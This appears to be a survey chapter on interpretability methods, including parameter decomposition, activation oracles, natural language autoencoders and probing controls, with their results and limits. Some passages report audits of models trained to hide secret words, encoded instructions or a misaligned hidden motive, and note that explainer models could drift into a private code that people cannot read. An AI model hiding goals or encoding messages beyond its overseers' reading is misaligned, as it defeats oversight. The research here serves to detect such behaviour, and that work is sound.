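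Useful and unwanted weights can overlap in size, so ignoring small weights doesn't reliably remove the unwanted ones. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions. In a note they describe as very preliminary, they suggest that interference may be the main obstacle to understanding a whole model from its weights. They think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

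In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained language model. Their one-layer transformer has 2.9 million parameters. In all-capitals text, it can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But in the table that links input tokens directly to output scores, the largest entry for "IN" is "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This entry does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it.

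To find such entries, Turner and colleagues measured how much each entry affects the model's output over about 537 million tokens. This ranking puts "T" and "E" at the top for "IN", and "utions" no longer appears near the top. The ranking is a useful filter, but it weakens the case for reading weights alone, because it takes a great deal of data to tell which weights matter.

Even after filtering, tens of millions of entries remain to be interpreted in a one-layer model. Writing out all the tables expanded the model to roughly 331 million entries. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, but about half of a random sample of entries helped the model's predictions on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units than tokens and latents would give shorter tables.

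### One prompt at a time

Another response to interference is to give up on explaining every input at once. Attribution graphs do this with transcoders, the sparse substitutes for MLPs introduced earlier. Each transcoder latent reads along one direction, u, and writes along another, d. If latent i has the value zᵢ on a prompt, its direct contribution to a latent j in a later layer is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · uⱼ)

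The first factor depends on the input, while the dot product depends only on the weights. If a "spider" latent has the value 3, and its dot product with the reading direction of an "eight" latent is 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to "eight". On a prompt without spiders it contributes nothing, however large the dot product is. So a large interference weight between two latents that never occur together doesn't appear in the graph. According to Olah and colleagues, this was the main reason for developing attribution graphs.

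To build an attribution graph, researchers run a prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed, which keeps the contributions simple. They then trace the largest contributions from the input tokens through the latents to the output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is an achievement for a model in commercial use, but the success rate is too low for a safety check.

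Holding attention fixed also prevents the graph from showing why the model attended where it did. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) raises a more basic objection to transcoders. A transcoder usually has many more units than the MLP it replaces, so it can learn to produce the right outputs by a method the MLP doesn't use. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues would rather take apart the original weights.

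### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of simple components. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in 2025. Each of its components was as large as the whole network, so it needed far too much memory for anything beyond toy models. A second version, stochastic parameter decomposition, followed the same year and split each weight matrix into much smaller pieces called subcomponents:

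W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

Each subcomponent reads its input along one direction, v, and writes along another, u, so its output for an input h is (v·h)u. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The remainder, Δ, is whatever the subcomponents don't capture, and training pushes it towards zero.

Bushnaq and colleagues set four requirements for a good decomposition of a network's weights. The pieces must add up to the original weights, each piece should be simple, and as few as possible should matter on any one input. Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter on an input must not change the network's output on that input.

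The last requirement matters most. A second neural network takes the activations as input and assigns each subcomponent an importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can be anything from g to 1, and compares the altered network's output with the original's. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with g = 0 can be on, off or anywhere in between, as can Δ.

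Testing every combination reveals mistakes that a single test would miss. Suppose that on some input, subcomponent A adds 2 to an output score and B subtracts 2. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that removes all the unimportant subcomponents together could wrongly label both as unimportant. Random masks that scale A by 0.6 and B by 0.5 give an error of only 0.2. The worst case is a mask of 1 on one and 0 on the other, which gives an error of 2. The 2026 version, adversarial parameter decomposition, adds an adversary that searches for such cases, using gradient ascent to find masks that damage the output. Training can then keep the error low only by marking both A and B as important.

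Without this requirement, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training example, marked as important only for that example, and so reproduce all the outputs without explaining anything. The requirement also prevents this, because the pieces for other examples may be switched on at any time, which would ruin the output. For the same reason, explanations of different inputs should be compatible. If one set of pieces handles French text and another handles code, the network should still handle both with the two sets combined.

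Simplicity requires a separate penalty, because two unrelated mechanisms can share a single subcomponent. Training therefore adds an extra penalty for subcomponents that matter on many tokens, which makes them more likely to split.

### What the decomposition found, and what breaks it

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding and unembedding, into 38,912 subcomponents. Most went unused. In the main run, only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million, and about 205 mattered at a typical token.

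They also varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number. The number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders given more latents used nearly all of them. The stable count suggests that the number of active subcomponents reflects structure in the network rather than how many were available.

Many of the subcomponents are interpretable. One responds to words that tend to come before "is", such as "there" and "it". Others explain behaviour that no single attention head accounts for. Several heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, mostly because of one pair of subcomponents that spans those heads. Removing the pair's contribution removed this pattern from all the heads.

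The researchers also edited the model by changing one subcomponent's output, so that the model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. But the example was hand-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects.

The reconstruction is less impressive. With all the subcomponents on and Δ left out, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 82% of its training. With only the important subcomponents on, it did about as well as the original had after 8% to 12%. That is similar to the 10% for the GPT-4 SAE described earlier, although the SAE replaced activations at only one layer of a far larger model.

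An example with brackets shows how a decomposition can mislead even when it gives the right answer. After the text "< u , v", the model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the subcomponents that carry information out of the second layer's attention reduced this to 0.015. The same removal in a stripped-down version that kept only the important subcomponents left the probability close to 1, so someone using that version would have concluded that this attention layer was irrelevant. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, much closer to the result in the full model.

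The adversary can still break the decomposition if it searches for longer. The KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80, and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output bore no resemblance to the original. Removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues think a method could be much more robust than this one, but they don't want perfect robustness, because an adversary can also exploit the small random effects of parts that really are idle. It's still unclear how much robustness is enough, which makes it hard to know how far to trust an explanation that leaves out the unimportant pieces.

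### Narrower targets, more guidance and sparser networks

Decomposing only part of what a network does takes much less computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) chooses a set of inputs to explain and lets one large leftover component handle everything else. This method was used to extract the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. The extraction took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model built from these alone still handled CSS fairly well but failed on other languages.

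Their most convincing test was on a larger model with 12 layers. Python programmers often write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey picked two pairs of subcomponents that seemed specific to these lines and swapped their output directions. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and behaved almost the same on most other text. Training had not rewarded the decomposition for surviving such a swap, so this is good evidence that the model stores the associations in these subcomponents. Short memorised phrases are an easy case, though, and the researchers expect other knowledge to be harder to edit.

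Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to guide the search. They train an SAE-like code and a set of weight components together, so that each component is switched on by one latent. They also compare the decomposed matrix's output directly with the original matrix's output, rather than measuring the effect on the model's final output. The method worked on a matrix from Qwen-3-8B. Given five passages, four of which activated the same component, a language model picked the odd one out 57% of the time, compared with 22% for components from the adversarial method and 20% for guessing. Removing the components linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as precise as removing random ones, while the adversarial method did no better than random.

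Cao and colleagues achieved this apparent breakthrough in scale partly by dropping the losses that make the components add up to the original weights and keep them removable in any combination. They had found that these losses had mixed or harmful effects. The resulting components are easier to understand and edit, but there is less reason to believe that they are the network's own mechanisms. The comparison covers only one matrix in each of three models and relies on the researchers' own runs of the adversarial method.

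Another option is to train networks that are easier to read. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces nearly all the weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to interpret. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether the remaining weights can be interpreted individually. They removed a weight, collected the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing when the weight matters. To check the description on new text, they restored the weight only where the function predicted it would matter and measured how much of the lost performance came back.

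| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia, with 70 million parameters | 0.4% |

Sparsity helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description. Sparse training also reduces capability and, like the β-VAE, produces a new network instead of explaining one that people already use. Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, which found that the small, tidy circuits extracted from such models can misrepresent what the models compute.

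### The problem of scale

Scale is the main objection to reading weights, and at present it is a strong one. Researchers have applied SAEs to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, but the largest language model anyone has decomposed under all four of Bushnaq and colleagues' requirements has 67 million parameters. A trillion-parameter model is about 15,000 times as large. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that decomposing frontier models will require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known correct answer to guide the engineering. In Cao and colleagues' tests, components from the adversarial method were already no more coherent than chance on models with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters.

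Tables of connections grow even faster than the models, because they need an entry for every pair of units. Olah and colleagues mention transcoders with tens of millions of latents, which implies at least 100 trillion possible connections. They worry that researchers will eventually need billions of latents.

Supporters can reply that answering a particular question doesn't require reading the whole model. The targeted method supports this reply, but you have to choose the inputs first. It therefore gives up some of the appeal of reading weights, which was the hope of finding behaviour on inputs nobody thought to try.

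AI systems might also be able to read weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a report by Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra read and edited weights directly. It could name the game that a small network had learned to play. It also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of its weights. It could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could after inspecting their attention patterns.

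Ahmed ran a more sceptical test with Claude Opus 5.5, asking it to interpret image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters from a printout of their weights, without any tools. It correctly noticed that the output weights of one network fell into two groups, which were vehicles and animals. But it also recognised the format of a famous dataset, CIFAR-10, and seems to have filled in the class names from memory. When Ahmed changed the order of the classes, Claude still found the two groups, but every class name it gave was wrong. Even after Ahmed scrambled the weights, it guessed CIFAR-10 with 45% confidence. These were mostly single runs, and a model that could execute code might do much better. For now, a fluent description of a network's weights needs the same kind of testing as a label on an SAE latent.

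## Language models trained to describe activations

A verbalizer can describe an activation in whole sentences, while a lens only lists tokens. Verbalizers draw on all three routes. Like a lens, they use the network's own components, because developers usually start from a copy of the network under study. Some developers then train the copy on questions with known answers, much as they would train a probe. Others train it more like an SAE, to write descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation.

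### Putting an activation into a prompt

An activation has as many entries as a token's embedding, so it can take an embedding's place. Researchers write a prompt that contains a placeholder token, replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, and let the model continue the text. The model's attention layers can then use the activation as they would any word in the prompt.

Copies of a model can describe activations to some extent without being trained to, but training works much better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that their untrained copies wrote nonsense because they had never received a vector from a later layer in place of an embedding. They also scale the activation vector to be much longer than a typical embedding. They suspect this helps the vector pass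 through the early layers largely unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, add the activation to the residual stream instead. After the second layer, they change the vector h at the placeholder to

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

where v is the activation to interpret and ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), the model continues with (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The added vector always has the same length as h, so activations from different layers need no separate calibration.

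### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues call their verbalizers activation oracles. An oracle takes as input one or more activations and a question in ordinary English. Its training data contains about a million examples from three kinds of task.

| Task | What the oracle has to answer | Source of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Questions about a chatbot's instructions, such as what tone it has | The instructions, which the researchers know |
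| Classification | Yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review is positive | Labels from seven existing datasets |
| Context prediction | Which tokens came just before or after the activations | The text itself |

Context prediction needs no labels, so more examples can come from any text. It also helped the oracles generalise. With the total held at 400,000 examples, oracles trained on a mixture that included context prediction did better on most tests than those trained on only the other two tasks.

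The main tests used models that researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, even though its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. The best earlier method that examines a model's internals named it 4% of the time. On models that follow hidden, encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59% against 52%. For one of the three kinds of secret, though, the oracle did worse than making the model complete a sentence such as "The secret is", a method that needs no activations.

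Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released Qwen3 oracles often gave answers too vague to falsify, and confidently made things up when pushed to be specific.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of this to the training questions about system prompts. Many of these ask for details that the activations may not contain, which teaches the oracle to guess. They replaced them with questions about the target model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second part that could plausibly be answered from the first part's activations. Together with smaller changes, this raised the score on their test suite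 from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

They also found that some tests had underestimated the oracles. On one test for sycophancy, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Its AUC was 0.83, so its scores for "Yes" and "No" did contain information about the correct answer. Repeated sampling can filter out many of the remaining guesses. On a Taboo test, keeping only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but left an answer for only 19.4% of the cases.

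### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA) in May 2026. It describes an activation without being asked a specific question, whereas an auditor who asks an oracle whether a model represents its user as Russian has already suggested an answer.

An NLA has two parts. The verbalizer is a copy of the target network that takes an activation h and writes an explanation z of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads only the explanation, and a fitted linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ. Training tries to minimise the average of

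‖h − ĥ‖²

with every activation scaled to length one. This is the same kind of reconstruction error as in an SAE, but with a few paragraphs of English in place of the list of latents.

The verbalizer and the reconstructor first need a supervised warm start. The researchers cut off passages of text at random points and record the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point and summarizes it as four or five features. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries.

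The main stage no longer uses the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several explanations, and the reconstructor turns each into an estimate. The reconstructor learns by regression, adjusting its weights to bring the estimates closer to h. Gradients can't pass back through the choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. Its reward is the negative of the squared error. If four explanations have errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the first two more likely because their errors are below the average of 0.35, and makes the other two less likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that of its warm-start version.

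Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure progress by the fraction of variance explained. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.8 and the NLA's error is 0.24, the NLA explains 1 − 0.24/0.8 = 0.7 of the variance. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raises this to 0.6 to 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. Using an NLA also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens about every activation.

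Researchers can also use the reconstructor to test an explanation by editing it. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. At sufficient strength, this stopped the model from rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, but it is evidence that this part of the explanation described something that affected the output. Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit Claude models before release.

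### What the loss doesn't ask for

Any text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation gets a low loss, whether or not a person can read it or its claims are true, so the two models could develop a private code. In some early runs without the warm start, the explanations turned into garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code in their finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the variance explained only slightly. They think enough further training would probably produce a code.

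An explanation in plain English can also be false. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) gave a natural language autoencoder (NLA) a warm start on entirely implausible statements. After training, 99.3% of its statements were implausible, but it reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA. A good reconstruction score is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation is true.

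*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes identifying an activation from describing what it does. The reconstructor may be able to identify an activation from one clause of an explanation, while another clause makes an untested claim about the activation's role.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tried to measure this difference on one released NLA, using its reconstructor as a judge. Given an activation, the judge had to pick the NLA's own explanation over a rival text. It chose correctly in all 320 comparisons when the rival explained an activation from a different conversation, but only 60.2% of the time when the rival was the same explanation with one claim made false. The second result is hard to distinguish from guessing, since it comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points. The test also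 generously assumes that the NLA's own explanation is true, so some of the comparisons may have been between two partly false texts.

Squared error can also fail to reward a true and useful statement. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) gives an example with four equally likely activations: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). With no explanation, the reconstructor might output (1, 0), for a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, which averages 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out two activations, but the same output now has an error of 0 or 4, which still averages 2. No other output of length one does better, so the verbalizer gets no reward for halving the possibilities.

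Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and has it remove the noise using the explanation. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", an explanation that the original is horizontal helps a lot because it rules out "up".

### Invented details

NLA explanations usually get the subject right but many details wrong. Lek and colleagues ran an NLA on a sentence saying that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but variously gave that name as "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

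In one test of Anthropic's four released NLAs, a language model saw only the NLA's explanation and had to pick the source text's true continuation from ten candidates. In another, a second model saw the source text and checked every claim in the explanation against it.

| NLA for | True continuation picked | Claims the source contradicts or doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98.0% | 92.6% |
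| Gemma 3 12B | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.0% | 76.4% |

The explanations contain a lot of information about the particular text. The last column somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts every claim that the source neither states nor implies, which would include a correct report that a model plans to end a line with "rabbit". But this doesn't account for the invented names.

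Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about themes were more often true than claims about specifics, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and confirming important findings with other methods. It also acknowledges that false claims about a model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about a text, because anyone can check the text.

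More training doesn't seem to reduce false claims. In Anthropic's runs, their rate stayed roughly flat. When Lek and colleagues repeated the recipe on three open models, unsupported content increased as reconstruction improved. With Flow-NLA, unsupported content stayed near or below its starting level, while the explanations became about as useful as those from the standard recipe. The choice of loss is therefore probably part of the cause, although Flow-NLA doesn't directly reward truth either.

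### Recovering the prompt instead of reading the network

A verbalizer can answer correctly without revealing anything new about the network. It can recover the prompt from the activations, which researchers call text inversion, and then answer questions about the prompt like any other language model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether verbalizers convey anything beyond the prompt, using questions from earlier work, such as naming the currency of a country mentioned in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained verbalizer averaged 64% accuracy, and so did Llama given only the prompt and the question, without activations. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version did better, with 68% against 61%. They then trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from Llama's activations and gave the reconstructed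 text to an ordinary copy of Llama, which did better than the verbalizer on four of the six kinds of question. So a high score on these questions doesn't show that a verbalizer extracts anything from the activations beyond the prompt.

A better test needs facts that only the target model has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The prompts gave only names. When the attributes fitted stereotypes associated with the names, the verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. Shuffling the attributes between people reduced this to 3%, and with made-up names and attributes it got nothing right. Li and colleagues also trained the verbalizer, instead of the target, on the biographies. The verbalizer then named the right favourite food 45% of the time, with at most ten possible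 answers, so it must have been drawing on its own training.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes and had more success. Their oracles averaged 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% on open models, compared with 5% for untrained copies. They also question how much information the activations contain. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, even a linear probe scored only 18% to 38%. A verbalizer's low score is therefore weak evidence that it can't read the network. The 45% result is still a problem, because the target contained no information to read.

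NLAs sometimes quote sentences from a prompt, but they can't simply copy out a long one, because their explanations are shorter than many of the texts in their training data. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence against text inversion in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They added and subtracted activations, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the resulting vectors to the four released NLAs. No prompt had produced these vectors, so the NLAs had none to recover. At the most informative position, 80% to 87% of the explanations still named the expected word, such as "queen", and almost none mentioned the subtracted word.

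### Blind spots after fine-tuning

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that oracles were worse at reading a model when their training activations came from that model. They tested Taboo models based on Qwen3-8B, each hiding one of five words. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on activations from the original Qwen recovered the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on activations from a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on activations from a model with the same secret.

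The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and a "moon" oracle did the reverse. A linear probe could still identify the secret word from the oracle's activations, so they contained the information even though it didn't reach the answer. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 restored more of the word's probability than undoing it in other layers.

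The oracle may have learned to ignore the secret because it was present throughout training but was never the right answer to a question. This could be a serious problem for auditors who have no clean earlier version of a suspect model. The evidence is limited to five words and one base model, and the effect was much smaller for models trained to refuse questions about their secret. Such blind spots aren't inevitable, since an NLA that started from a deliberately misaligned model did mention that model's hidden motive in one of Anthropic's audits.

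### Tests closer to auditing

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) introduced tests that resemble an auditor's questions. One measures whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reveal knowledge that a model has but doesn't report. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, old books and English essays, and asked for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 ways of phrasing the request, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. This is good evidence that NLAs can do more than recover the prompt. But the test only works on fairly weak models, because Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone.

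Another test concerns why a model got a question wrong. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. The researchers removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error, and a judge tried to determine this from an NLA explanation. Performance improved only during the first 100 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

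An improved version of the NLA takes activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of activations from earlier in the text. In the last 50 training steps, a language model checks the explanations, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the checkable claims substantially more accurate. Performance elsewhere dropped little, except in detecting concepts that the researchers had artificially added to the activations. Applying this reward throughout training made the explanations vague and full of hedges.

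The improved NLA beat the standard one on most tests, but not on explaining wrong answers or guessing bloggers' ages. In all the versions Bazzani and Mossing tried, scores for identifying a book's period and for naming the method behind a mathematical answer rose early in training and then fell, even as reconstruction kept improving. They suspect that as training continues, details that help rebuild the activation displace details that would help an auditor.

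## Does the network use the information that can be decoded from it?

A probe, a lens or a verbalizer may be used to correctly identify a passage as Spanish even when the network doesn't use that information to choose its next word. Critics of these methods therefore say that successful decoding only shows that the information is present. Defenders reply that the information only has to be present for a detector to work.

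Whether the network needs to use the decoded information depends on the goal. A company can use a probe to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack even if the network never uses that information. Barez and colleagues accept probes for this kind of monitoring, but they advise against judging a model's safety from probe results. But anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to find information the network uses, because editing a representation it doesn't use has no effect.

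### A variable that nothing reads

Suppose a layer has two entries, where the first holds the amount of French and the second the amount of dog. The next layer computes 3 × (first entry) + 0 × (second entry). A probe with weights (0, 1) reads the amount of dog perfectly, but setting the second entry to zero never changes the next layer's output. The probe would be just as accurate if the next layer's second weight were 3, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the amount of dog.

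Trained networks can also retain information from earlier processing that they no longer use. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ( [ { } ] ). Depth is the number of brackets still open, which in this string goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. Choosing the right type of closing bracket depends on which open bracket came last, not on how many are open. A linear probe could still predict depth, with a correlation of 0.67, but erasing the depth direction did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task.

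The networks use attention to match brackets. At a closing bracket, about 98% of the second layer's attention goes to the matching opening bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs was almost 1, and masking that link lowered it by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for masking a random link.

However, these networks do appear to use the information the probes decode, at least sometimes. Sharma and colleagues also removed the probes' directions from the query and key vectors, which determine where attention goes. Attention to the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The directions apparently help direct attention, which erasing them from the residual stream had not revealed. We can't rule out use by looking up a weight and seeing that it is zero, as we could in the two-entry example.

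### Control tasks and random networks

There is an even more basic worry, which is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that predates GPT-2. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random. "Dog" might be an adverb in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They then define

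selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because word identity is easier to decode there.

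Memorising also explains why probes can be accurate on networks with random, untrained weights. A random network turns different words into different vectors, so little information about the input is lost. A probe trained on examples where "dog" is labelled as a noun can match the vector for "dog" to that label, which is usually correct because most words usually have the same part of speech. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation loses nothing, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's score with that of the same kind of probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network. The gap between the two scores is clearer with small training sets, because memorising words takes more examples than learning a general rule. SAEs need a similar baseline, since dictionaries with nearly random directions can also score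 well.

Low selectivity isn't always caused by the probe, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model. The probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions whether success on random tags must come from the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, and the activations may make the word very easy to identify.

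A control is better when it is designed around the shortcut a particular probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which leaves only this shortcut. The real probes beat the control by an average of 0.284 AUC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. They must therefore use information besides position, but a control task can't show whether the network uses it too.

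### Erasing a concept

To find out whether the network uses a property, researchers have to change its activations and see what happens to the output. One way is to erase what a probe reads. If w is the probe's weight vector, they replace each activation h with

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and let the rest of the network run. The probe's weighted sum is now zero on every input. If the network gets worse at a task, this is evidence that it was using the property. The method is known as amnesic probing. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, recount its main finding, from 2021, that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how important the property is to the task.

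They add that an erasure should be complete, removing all of the property, and selective, changing nothing else. Both are hard to achieve, even in the toy layer used earlier to compare classifiers. In that layer, French lies along (1, 0), dog lies along (1, 1), and the correct readout for French is (1, −1).

| Passage | Before erasing French | After |
|---|---|---|
| French, no dog | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
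| French, with dog | (5, 3) | (4, 4) |
| Not French, no dog | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Not French, with dog | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

The readout for French is now zero in every row. But the four activations still differ, so a nonlinear probe could pick out the French passages. The second entry, which measures how much a passage is about dogs, has also gone up by one in both French passages. Researchers often fit a new probe after each erasure and remove its direction too, until no linear probe works. In this layer, a second round would remove everything, including the information about dogs.

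A drop in performance after erasing a property may come from damage to something else. Erasing random directions helps estimate how large a drop such damage could cause. In the bracket networks, removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by about 0.2 on average, so a drop of that size would not have been evidence that a property mattered.

If performance doesn't drop, the network may have a second copy of the information or another way to get it. Sharma and colleagues also trained four networks to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of them, masking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth got some of the information through the first layer, so they had to mask both links.

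### Patching and steering

Activation patching copies part of an activation from a network's run on one input into its run on another. Researchers run the network on an input that has the property and record the part of the activation that is expected to encode it. They then run the network on an input without the property, overwrite the same part with the recorded values and let the run continue. If the output changes as though the second input had the property, the copied part is sufficient for that effect.

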